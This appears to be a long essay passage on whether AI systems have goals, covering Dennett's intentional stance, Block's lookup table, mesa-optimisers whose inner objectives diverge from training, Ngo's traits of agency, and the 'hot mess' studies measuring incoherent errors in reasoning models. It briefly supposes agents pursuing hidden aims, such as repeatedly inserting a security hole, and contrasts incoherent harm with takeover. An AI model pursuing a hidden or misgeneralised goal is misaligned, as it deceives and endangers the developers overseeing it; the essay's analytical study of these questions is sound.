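Using a rule for the squares shortens the description only if the rule takes up fewer bits than it saves. With 33 per cent of the dots flipped, it still might, and a faint pattern remains. With 50 per cent flipped, the pattern is gone, and no description is shorter than the full list. The website Geometry Matters reproduces a similar test by Tyler Millhouse, who added increasing noise to a 65 KB checkerboard image. The compressed file grew from 1 KB to 19, 30, 46, 58 and finally 65 KB.

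Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anybody has found that description. Patterns therefore come in degrees, but their existence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A description can also be made shorter by leaving out the exceptions and accepting some errors. In Dennett's example of pictures with different amounts of noise, "five black squares" is wrong about only one dot in a hundred in the cleanest picture. Ascribing a goal similarly trades some accuracy for brevity. "She wants to keep her queen" is much shorter than a list of what a chess player would do in every position, and it will sometimes be wrong.

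Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity summarises a great deal about how the object will tip and fall, even though nobody could find it by cutting the object open. He contrasts it with his equally well-defined but uninformative "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost.

Dennett accepts that this realism has limits. People deceive themselves and hold contradictory beliefs, and two accounts of what such a person wants may predict their behavior equally well overall but disagree about particular cases. He thinks that in such a case there is no fact about which account is right, though it is a fact that the two predict equally well. Those who think goals are inner structures would expect one account to match what is in the person's head.

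The compression test also has a weakness that matters for goals, because it applies to data that somebody has already described. The dots come already described, but an observer of a chess program has to decide that certain printed letters are moves and that one of the moves is a threat. A sufficiently generous interpreter could introduce the pattern at this stage. To guard against that, observers need to decide how they will classify behaviour before they see it, and count any complexity in the classification towards the length of the description.

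### Why the stance works

Dennett remarks that if astrology correctly predicted some people's lives, we would want to know why, and the astrologers might have no idea. The success of the intentional stance also needs an explanation, and his is evolution.

Dennett explains the reasoning by imagining a distant planet whose inhabitants may be very unlike people. If natural selection has shaped them, they will usually respond to at least the more common events around them in ways that help them survive and reproduce. An observer can find out what endangers and what benefits creatures built like them, and from this estimate which goals would serve them best and what information they would need. The observer can then ascribe those goals and beliefs to them and use these to predict their behavior. The creatures' needs give the observer a fixed starting point, which seemed to be missing in the case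 of the man under the tree.

Dennett's argument moves from selection to prediction without using the axioms of expected utility theory. The mouse has to be sensible about cats and cheese, but it doesn't need complete preferences over every possible lottery. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the coherence theorems, but its conclusion is also weaker, because it covers only rough rationality in familiar circumstances.

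Even that much assumes that selection has had long enough to produce good designs. Dennett thought evolution must do its job over the long run. He explained the success of economics similarly, saying that people are generally good approximations of the ideal operator in a market, though the people who make Allais's choices show how rough the approximation can be. It also assumes that the events are common ones. The bird that attacked its reflection in Omohundro's bumper was well designed for the environment its species evolved in, which had no bumpers.

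He also assumes that true beliefs help a creature survive. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, later treated this as a default presumption and looked at the exceptions. Some false beliefs, such as delusions, come from a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs. Others arise while that system is working normally, because the information it receives is incomplete or wrong. An observer can often allow for the second kind by asking what the creature has been able to find out, but delusions are much harder to predict from the intentional stance.

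The explanation also doesn't specify a mechanism. Dennett predicts that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would answer thirty-five if asked what seven times five is. He would predict the same of any Martians we could talk to, whatever they had in place of brains, so the prediction's success can't show how mathematicians do arithmetic. He calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it takes for granted the intelligence that a psychologist is supposed to explain. He describes this assumed intelligence as a loan that the theorist has to repay by finding a mechanism that would produce the behaviour.

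### From evolution to training

Training is also a form of selection, so the argument might apply to AI systems too. It applies easily to a program trained to win at chess. Winning takes the place of survival, and the observer can ask which subgoals and information would help the program win.

The goals of language models are harder to predict. The first stage of training teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, which gives an observer good reason to expect that it will pick up a lot of information, but much less reason to expect any particular desire. The text comes from people who wanted incompatible things, and a model can predict all of them well without sharing any of their aims. Later training that rewards completed tasks or answers that people like gives the observer a more definite starting point. That starting point is still the outcome that training rewarded, which may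 differ from the one the developers intended.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) discusses whether language models have beliefs. Some critics say that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", whose outputs merely fit its inputs statistically, and that its answers vary too much with the wording of the question to express stable beliefs. List cites a reply by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system that only minimises its errors in predicting text might still do better with an accurate map of the world, just as people who want to get from Prague to Toronto do better with true beliefs about flights. Researchers have to find out whether a given model has such a map.

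### Applying the stance to AI

Some writers on AI safety conclude from Dennett that it is a mistake to ask whether an AI system is really an agent, and that we can sensibly ask only how well a description in terms of goals predicts the system, compared with the other descriptions an observer has. Some add that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. This further claim is inconsistent with Dennett's answer to Nozick, which is that the pattern picked out by a description in terms of goals is there for anyone to find, including Martians who have no use for it.

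Others have applied the intentional stance to language models. They ascribe beliefs to a model based on its training text, and a goal based on the task its user sets. They argue mainly that the physical and design stances are useless here, since nobody can predict a chatbot's reply from its hardware or its code. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives a strong version of this premise, arguing that a theory of a large neural network would be a list of billions of connection strengths, and that the only way to get a prediction from it would be to run the network. But Worden concludes that without a manageable theory, passing a test shows only that the network passed that test. Shah likewise doubts that the intentional stance by itself can justify predictions about new situations.

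The argument also leaves out a better version of the design stance, which treats training as the designer. An image classifier was trained to sort pictures into categories, and knowing this predicts its behaviour better than attributing a desire to it would. For a language model, "it continues text much as its training text would have continued" is a serious alternative to "it wants to help". We have reason to accept the intentional description only if it predicts the model's behaviour better than that alternative does.

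List finds Dennett's criterion too dependent on interpretation, so he treats the explanatory success of an intentional description as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but the ability to drive doesn't consist in having a licence. Physicists likewise have reason to believe in gravity because it explains so much. Dennett holds that a system is an agent if the intentional stance reliably predicts everything it does. List would say that such a system is very probably an agent, but that later discoveries about how it works could show otherwise. His position seems safer for anyone dealing with an unfamiliar kind of machine, though it requires him to say what agency is. He answers that an agent acts towards goals on the basis of states that represent how things are and how they should be.

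List's main subject is free will, which he thinks also requires alternatives to choose from and causal control over the choice. He doesn't claim that any current AI system has free will. On his account of control, a committee member's intention to vote yes causes her to raise her arm if she wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and would also have raised it with the intention in similar circumstances. One can apply the same test to a goal ascribed to an AI system. If the system would have done the same thing without the goal, the goal was the wrong explanation of its behavior.

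### Seeing minds that aren't there

People are bad judges of whether something has a mind. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described a drama of pursuit, fear and escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations for this. According to one, people evolved to be too quick to detect agents because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush in the wind for one only wastes a moment.

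Conversation makes the bias stronger. Users credited ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, with understanding, even though it produced its replies from simple rules. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. They report an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that the impression soon disappears when one talks to ELIZA but persists with today's models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only make the illusion last longer.

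This does not refute Dennett, because an impression of a mind is not a successful prediction. Heider and Simmel's viewers told their story about movements they had already seen. A fair test would be to stop the film and ask them what the large triangle will do next. Similarly, someone who thinks ELIZA understands them should expect it to notice if they contradict themselves, but it won't. The forecasts should be written down before the behaviour occurs and compared with forecasts from someone who ascribes no goals.

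A language model's statements about its own wants are weak evidence in such a test. Dennett noticed that language makes desires look more definite than they are. A customer asks for some baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. The customer can give a number, but he had no number in mind when he ordered. A model will also answer when asked what it wants, and its answer may have no connection to how it acts. It is better to change the circumstances, as the experimenter did with the mouse's bar, and see whether the model finds another way to the same result.

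Systems that imitate people raise a difficulty that other systems don't. Suppose a user asks a model to write the part of a jealous husband. Readers can often predict the next line correctly from what the husband believes and wants, but this doesn't show that the model has those desires. Freire and colleagues cite a suggestion by Murray Shanahan and others that we should understand a model's dialogue generally as role-play of this kind. We can check whether a desire belongs to the character by changing the part. If the user asks for the wife's lines and the jealousy vanishes, it belonged to the husband. If husband and wife both keep finding reasons to recommend the same brand of car, then ascribing to the model a desire to sell that car will predict its next play better than studying the characters will.

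## The view that goals are structures inside a system

Dennett contrasts his own position with the view that asking whether somebody has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus. On that view, an observer can guess from the symptoms, often reliably, but the answer depends on what is inside the person. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) notes Eric Schwitzgebel's 2011 judgment that probably most philosophers of mind accept some version of this view for beliefs. Applied to goals, the view implies that a system could behave exactly as if it had a goal without having one.

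### A machine that looks up its replies

A lookup table replaces a calculation with a stored list of answers. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of a program that has to multiply two numbers between 1 and 100. The program can do the multiplication each time, or it can store all 10,000 answers and look up the right one, and it gives the same answers either way.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a table like this for conversation. A judge chats by teletype for an hour with something in another room. People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the second party's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin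 with those three sentences, and so on. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it always has a sensible reply.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like the possession of thought or reason, but his example works for goals too. Suppose the programmers decide that Aunt Bertha wants her nephew to take her home. The machine's replies will include complaints about the chair, questions about the time and refusals of every offer of tea. Anyone who ascribes to the machine a desire to go home will predict these replies well, even though it only matches strings of text.

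Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule intelligence out. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds work differently from ours. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he thinks the intelligence would be the machine's own. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation.

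We already reason like this about people. If we discover that Jones is playing two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, we stop crediting him with brilliant play. His moves may defend his queen very cleverly, but they aren't evidence of his own ability.

### The objection from size

The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers could save space by using a tree that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. But if the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

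Dennett has called the table a "fantasy". The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper arguing that no memorising machine could pass such a test. The size of the table matters a great deal to an interpretationist, as philosophers call someone with Dennett's kind of view. A real system that replies sensibly to whatever the judge types can't have stored all its replies, so it must work them out from something much smaller. In terms of Dennett's dot pictures, Block's machine stores every dot, while a real system has room only for the rule and some exceptions. Good enough behaviour is therefore strong evidence that a real system has the right kind of structure.

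Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. An interpretationist could amend the claim to exclude systems whose searches grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block says an interpretationist who does this concedes his point, since the new condition is about what happens inside the system.

Block also describes a machine that might avoid the exponential growth by calculating the movements of every particle in a person's body and typing whatever that person would have typed. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. The example is less convincing than the table, because the simulation would reproduce whatever does the planning in the person's brain. Someone who thinks goals are structures inside a system could reasonably say that the simulation has goals.

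Other critics reject different parts of the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the lookup machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the example should not involve sentient beings who create the table by acting out the replies, as Block's programmers do. Block's strange answer is that it is logically possible for the stored strings to come into existence without any programmers.

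Block seems right that being predictable as having a goal isn't the same as having one. The objection from size still matters for judging real systems, because nobody will ever encounter his machine, but smaller lookup tables are common and neural networks can memorise. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which wraps round as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After 10,000 rounds of training it had learned a general method and did well on both. Its answers to the training examples were equally good before and after, so someone who saw only those answers couldn't have told which method it was using.

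### Search guided by an inner objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most influential account of the missing structure in AI safety. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A chess program that scores possible moves and picks the best is an optimiser.

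It is harder to tell whether a trained network is an optimiser, because nobody wrote its algorithm. Training searches for network settings that score well on a measure the developers chose. The resulting network may follow a collection of rules of thumb, or it may run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind a mesa-optimiser, and its objective the mesa-objective. This objective can differ from the developers' measure, as long as pursuing it scored well during training.

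They compare training with evolution, though they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. Plants mostly follow heuristics that evolution selected, but human brains also search for ways to get what people want. This search led people to build computers, although evolution never selected anyone for doing so. It also leads some people to decide not to have children, which is a poor choice in terms of reproductive fitness.

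Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the one an ideal observer would infer from everything the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, for the same reason that Alex's twitching counts as optimal, and it is just as uninformative. If a system chooses its outputs by an inner objective, the objective the observer infers is more likely to be useful. On this account, inner goals help explain why the intentional stance works when it does.

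Their maze example shows why the difference matters. A developer rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will behave identically in those mazes, so the developer can't tell which one it is by watching it there. The two will behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

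Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the definition in a footnote. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Ngo's six traits

In 2020 Ngo raised two further problems with their definition. It isn't clear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also doesn't distinguish human planners from another optimiser, gradient descent, the standard method of improving a network through many small adjustments.

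Ngo was also dissatisfied with Dennett's account of agency, which he concluded doesn't reduce agency to simpler concepts that are easier to work with. He accepted that calling something an agent is a modelling choice that makes sense only at some levels of description. But he thought the intentional stance works only for someone who already knows roughly which goals a system is likely to have. We have that knowledge about people, but we can't assume it applies to a neural network with a trillion connections, since that is what we need a theory of agency to establish.

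One reader replied that goals are simple compared with the behaviour they explain, so an observer has relatively few to choose from. This supports Dennett's view somewhat, but in the maze "reach doors" and "reach red things" are both simple. Dennett would normally appeal to evolution to narrow the choice, so Ngo's complaint is strongest for systems whose training provides no clear substitute for survival.

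Ngo's alternative was to list the abilities that make a system goal-directed, each of which comes in degrees:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model trained only on abstract third-person data might know a great deal about the world and leave itself out.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
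- Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only partly, since they also follow rules.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or a long time in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best, which is coherence in the sense of parts that work towards one end.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change.

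A satellite navigation program counts as an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searches for the quickest route. Ngo would call it consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic, but would say it has little or none of the other traits. His list therefore seems better at picking out the systems that worry people, but it may still face the difficulty about representation. The same reader objected that a system with the first three traits is really just an optimiser, and still needs an objective to judge plans by. Ngo answered that his version requires a system to represent the values of its choices, not an objective function, and admitted that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was.

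### Two tests for language models

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, both of which nearly every theory of these states requires.

They think language models pass the first test because the models meet the five conditions that the philosophical theories they survey impose on representations. An internal state should carry information about the world, influence what the system does and support sensible reasoning. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and some selection process should have produced it for that purpose. Their main example is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board almost perfectly from the network's internal activity.

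The Othello network also shows why one test isn't enough. It learned to produce legal moves, which requires keeping track of the board but not trying to win. A system can therefore represent its environment accurately without having a goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether models have dispositions to act. The best evidence in favour comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. One objection is that users set the agents' goals, and another is that each session typically starts with no memory of the last. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that training models to behave well gives them shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The objection about users seems the weakest of these, since an employee can sincerely want to finish a job that someone else assigned. The memory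 objection depends on how developers build the agent, because they can give it files that last between sessions.

Goldstein and Levinstein take the objection from instability most seriously. If small changes in the wording of a request produce very different behaviour, it is hard to say that the model is using various means to reach one end. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or the varied behaviour might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The first reply allows the model to have goals, but they would last for only one conversation and be of little use for predicting the next. The second covers every conversation, and researchers could test it by looking for a common cause inside the model.

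### Agency without a single threshold

Dung describes a system by its profile on five dimensions rather than by a single test that separates agents from everything else. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Autonomy means acting without someone else's prompting and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy means affecting the world without someone else's help, and intentionality means acting for reasons. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on the other four dimensions. Two systems may each score higher on different dimensions, so it may make no sense to ask which is more of an agent.

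Dung accepts Dennett's criterion for minimal goal-directedness, by which even bacteria are slightly goal-directed. A high level requires a system to represent how valuable different outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and to combine the two when it chooses. Dung contrasts this with habit, in which a system learns only which actions tend to pay off in which situations.

Suppose two mice have learned to press a bar for food, and the food then makes both of them ill. One presses only from habit, so it will keep pressing until it has had enough bad results from doing so. The other represents the food as the outcome of pressing and no longer values it, so it can stop at once. The mice behaved identically while the food was good, but their internal structures differed, and this difference shows in their behaviour after the food has made them ill.

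Dung's account eases the dispute somewhat, because he can agree with Dennett about bacteria and with Dennett's critics about planning. But it doesn't give a yes-or-no answer. A developer deciding whether a model needs special precautions, for example, would have to work out which dimensions matter for the danger in question.

### Where the two views disagree

Suppose a system works by looking up stored responses, and a goal perfectly predicts its behaviour in every situation it could meet. The system has that goal on Dennett's view but not on the structural view. Observing its behaviour could not settle the disagreement, because we have assumed that the goal predicts all of it.

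The views can also disagree about a program that searches for plans that score well on an inner objective. If the program is so bad at foreseeing results that the objective doesn't help predict what it does, Hubinger and colleagues would still call it an optimiser, but Dennett would have no reason to ascribe the goal to it. Some interpretationists accept a compromise that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call supplemented interpretationism. On this view, being interpretable as having beliefs is enough for having them only if certain background conditions hold. But if one of those conditions excludes lookup tables, Block will say that the compromise concedes his point.

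For real systems, the views usually lead to the same investigation. Dennett asks for accurate predictions across many new situations, and these are also evidence of inner structure, because no system can store a response to everything. Someone who finds an objective inside a system must still apply List's test and check whether the system would have behaved differently without it.

Sometimes the structure is easy to find. In 2023 Park and colleagues built a simulated town whose inhabitants were programs that used a language model to plan each day. One program's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little besides the party unifies its many conversations. The goal is also a readable sentence in a file,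 and an experimenter could delete it to see whether the invitations stopped.

The remaining practical difference is how much to infer from a system's good record. Someone who thinks goals are structures inside the system will want to know what produced that record before trusting the system in unfamiliar circumstances.

### What selection can produce

Selection keeps systems because of what they do, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Ngo gives the example of insects, which sustain complex societies through evolved instincts without having that as a goal. Training can likewise produce a memorised list, a set of habits or a search guided by an inner objective, and all three may score equally well on the training tasks. On the structural view, only some of these involve goals. So even if selection removes all self-defeating behaviour, the resulting system may be just a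 collection of well-tuned heuristics.

Selection can still favour some mechanisms over others, though. Memory is limited, and the network that learned modular addition dropped its memorised answers once it had the general method. Some theorists have also proved that sufficiently competent agents must contain a model of their world. But neither a general method nor a model of the world is a goal, as the Othello network shows. Ngo thought the traits on his list would develop only if training selected for them, and that a system trained mainly to answer questions might become very intelligent without acquiring them.

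## The view that more capable systems are not more coherent

Ngo allowed that a system could become very intelligent without becoming much of an agent. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) went further and argued that greater intelligence tends to make things less coherent. He called this the "hot mess" theory, after the slang for a person whose life is in obvious disorder.

Sohl-Dickstein questioned the common assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue its goals relentlessly, which could be disastrous if those goals were slightly wrong. He called such a system "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or institution. He doubted the assumption because people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. He saw no support for it in language models either. When one behaved unexpectedly,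 it usually did something poorly thought out, and might do something else if the user changed the wording slightly. It almost never had a clear goal that conflicted with its instructions.

Sohl-Dickstein also had a more theoretical reason. Acting only to maximise one utility function is a very tight constraint, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more complex. Omohundro thought capable systems would find and remove their inconsistencies, but if Sohl-Dickstein is right, greater intelligence usually adds more inconsistency than it removes.

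### Ranking sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein collected opinions because there is no agreed way to measure the intelligence or coherence of a crow, a company and a chatbot on one scale. He recruited 14 people he knew, who all had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in total. Five people, including one who had written a list, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence.

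Sohl-Dickstein told the first group to judge capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively each entity used it. He asked the second group one question in three wordings:

- How well can the entity's behaviour be explained as trying to optimise a single fixed utility function?
- How well does its behaviour fit a consistent set of goals?
- To what degree is it "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

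He didn't tell anyone his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entities on both qualities.

Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the smarter entities were ranked as less coherent. Comparisons between categories were less clear-cut. Models were ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. At least one person ranked every organisation as smarter than every individual human, because organisations are made of humans and there was no other obvious way to compare the two.

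People who ranked intelligence largely agreed with one another, but those who ranked coherence often disagreed wildly. Sohl-Dickstein says this disagreement should make us suspicious about what the coherence question measured, and he describes the survey as a pilot.

The three wordings may partly explain the rankings. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique by the LessWrong writer RobertM, points out that the first two wordings favour anything with a simple, well-defined aim, so a thermostat ranks as more coherent than Google. The third wording is about parts that work against each other, as in a person who keeps making the same resolution and breaking it. An organisation can have complicated aims and still be well run. The rankings may therefore partly show that smarter things pursue more complicated goals, which is much less surprising than if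 they were worse at pursuing them. Sohl-Dickstein himself mentions a similar possibility, that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because we understand fewer of their actions.

Even if the ranking is right, a less coherent agent may achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability and a fraction of 0.9 has an effectiveness of 9, while one with 100 units and a fraction of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 30.

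A more powerful agent seems able to harm a weaker one without being more coherent. People ranked as less coherent than simpler animals in the survey, yet people have driven many species to extinction. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, took it to assume that the more powerful agent must also be the more coherent one to do such harm. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thinks it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment than how coherent it is. Sohl-Dickstein expects the harm from incoherent systems to look more like industrial accidents than like a takeover.

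### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues used measurements instead of opinions in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026). The paper examines whether AI models that fail tend to fail the same way each time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might, or differently each time.

They used a standard piece of statistics:

error = bias² + variance

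Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has bias but no variance. If it instead read two kilos too heavy half the time and two kilos too light the rest, its average would be right, and all of its error would come from variance.

Error-incoherence is then a simple ratio:

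error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

It is 0 if all the error is consistent and 1 if all of it is scatter.

Suppose two models each take a ten-question test ten times, and each question has four options. The first model, Constant, gives the same answers every time, seven right and three wrong. On each question, the second model, Scatter, picks the right answer seven times and each of the three wrong options once. Both have an accuracy of 70 per cent.

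If we write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and a wrong one as, for example, (0, 1, 0, 0), the error is the squared distance between them, which is 1 + 1 = 2. Each model is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so its average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Constant's answers never vary, so all of its error is bias. Scatter's average answer to each question is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The squared distance from that average to the right answer is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.12, which is the bias, and the remaining 0.48 is variance.

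| Model | Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Scatter | 70% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

A user who asks Scatter each question ten times and takes the most common answer gets every question right, but doing the same with Constant doesn't improve the results.

For most of their results, Hägele and colleagues measured distance with logarithms instead of squares, but they found the same pattern both ways.

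### The models and the tasks

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes that anyone can download. These are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since superseded all of these, so the results are better evidence about how to measure incoherence than about how today's best models fail.

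The models faced four kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects;
- 500 tasks from SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix a real fault in a software project and automatic tests check the result;
- safety questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its training objectives;
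- a synthetic task in which small networks learned to imitate an optimiser.

Hägele and colleagues sampled the language models' answers to each question at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, they put ten different sets of worked examples before each question and ran the model three times with each set. The variance they measured therefore includes the model's sensitivity to its context as well as chance. Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every run of one safety question about being disconnected, but they chose this example because it was among the most variable.

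The synthetic task directly tests whether networks learn what to aim for before they learn to aim reliably. It can be pictured as moving a ball down the side of an uneven bowl. A simple program moves the ball in steps of a fixed length until it nears the bottom. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of these runs in a four-dimensional bowl and trained networks of different sizes to predict each next step from the ball's current position. They then let each network move the ball by its own predictions for 2,048 steps, from 4,096 starting points.

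The networks always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so repeating a journey from the same starting point would give the same result. Variance in this experiment measures how much the end points differ between journeys that began in different places, which is related to variation between repeated runs but not the same.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found this on every task, whether they measured length by the text a model wrote, the actions an agent took or the steps of the synthetic optimiser. Models also made more errors on questions that took longer. Both bias and variance grew, but variance grew faster.

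Models reason for longer on harder questions, so this result alone can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. To do that, Hägele and colleagues split a model's runs on each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence.

The experimenters also told models to reason for longer, using a setting that developers provide. This improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore went with scattered errors when a model produced it unprompted, but mostly not when the experimenters asked for it. This suggests that length itself isn't the main cause of scattered errors. A model may instead reason at length because it is unsure and keeps changing direction.

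Combining several answers also reduces the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group and the bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts. This is less useful to an agent acting in the world, because it can't repeat an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, and average the results.

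The results for model size are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long one of the Qwen3 models reasoned about them. On the easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models had somewhat higher error-incoherence, because extra size reduced bias about as fast as on the other questions but reduced variance much more slowly. The larger models still made fewer errors overall.

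Results for other model families were similar but noisy. RobertM notes that for Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

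In the synthetic task, larger networks had much less bias but only somewhat less variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. This is the clearest result about size, but the networks were tiny, with at most about five million parameters, and they learned only to roll a ball down a bowl.

### What a share of the error leaves out

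RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how much error there is. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it hardly ever makes an error, so calling it a hot mess would be absurd.

Suppose Scatter, from the worked example, improves until it is right 97 per cent of the time and picks each wrong option 1 per cent of the time. Its error falls from 0.6 to 0.06, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.8 to 0.98. This happens because bias is squared in the formula, so it shrinks faster than variance as mistakes become rarer. A model whose errors are pure scatter will therefore look more incoherent as it improves, even though its behaviour is becoming more consistent by any ordinary standard.

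Constant output raises the opposite problem. RobertM points out that a broken model which always gives the same output counts as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers accepted this in reply. A defender of the work answered that it doesn't matter much, since the question is what happens to highly capable systems and nobody is worried about the goals of a broken one. That is fair, but a low incoherence score is still no evidence of a goal. A model that repeats the same mistake in chemistry, for example, is probably just misinformed about chemistry.

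A high score doesn't rule out a goal either. The formula becomes very simple for a software test that a model either passes or fails. If the model passes the test in a proportion p of its runs:

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error-incoherence = p

An agent that passes a test in 27 of 30 runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test. The score is the same whether the three failures were unrelated slips or the same security hole inserted three times. But the difference matters a lot to a developer who wants to know whether the agent has a hidden aim.

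The measure also doesn't capture whether a model is consistent within a run. If an agent competently pursues one wrong goal in one run and a different one in the next, its failures will look scattered, but each run could do as much harm as if the goal had been permanent. One commenter doubts that such an agent would be stable, because it would have to keep its goal throughout a long task yet be liable to pick another at the start of the next. Language models may be an exception, since separate conversations often start without memory of each other.

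Variation isn't always a mistake. A good player of rock, paper, scissors has to be unpredictable, and a novelist wants several different suggestions for the next chapter. These examples are a reason not to treat variance as incoherence in general, but they are a weak objection to the results on GPQA, where each question has one right answer.

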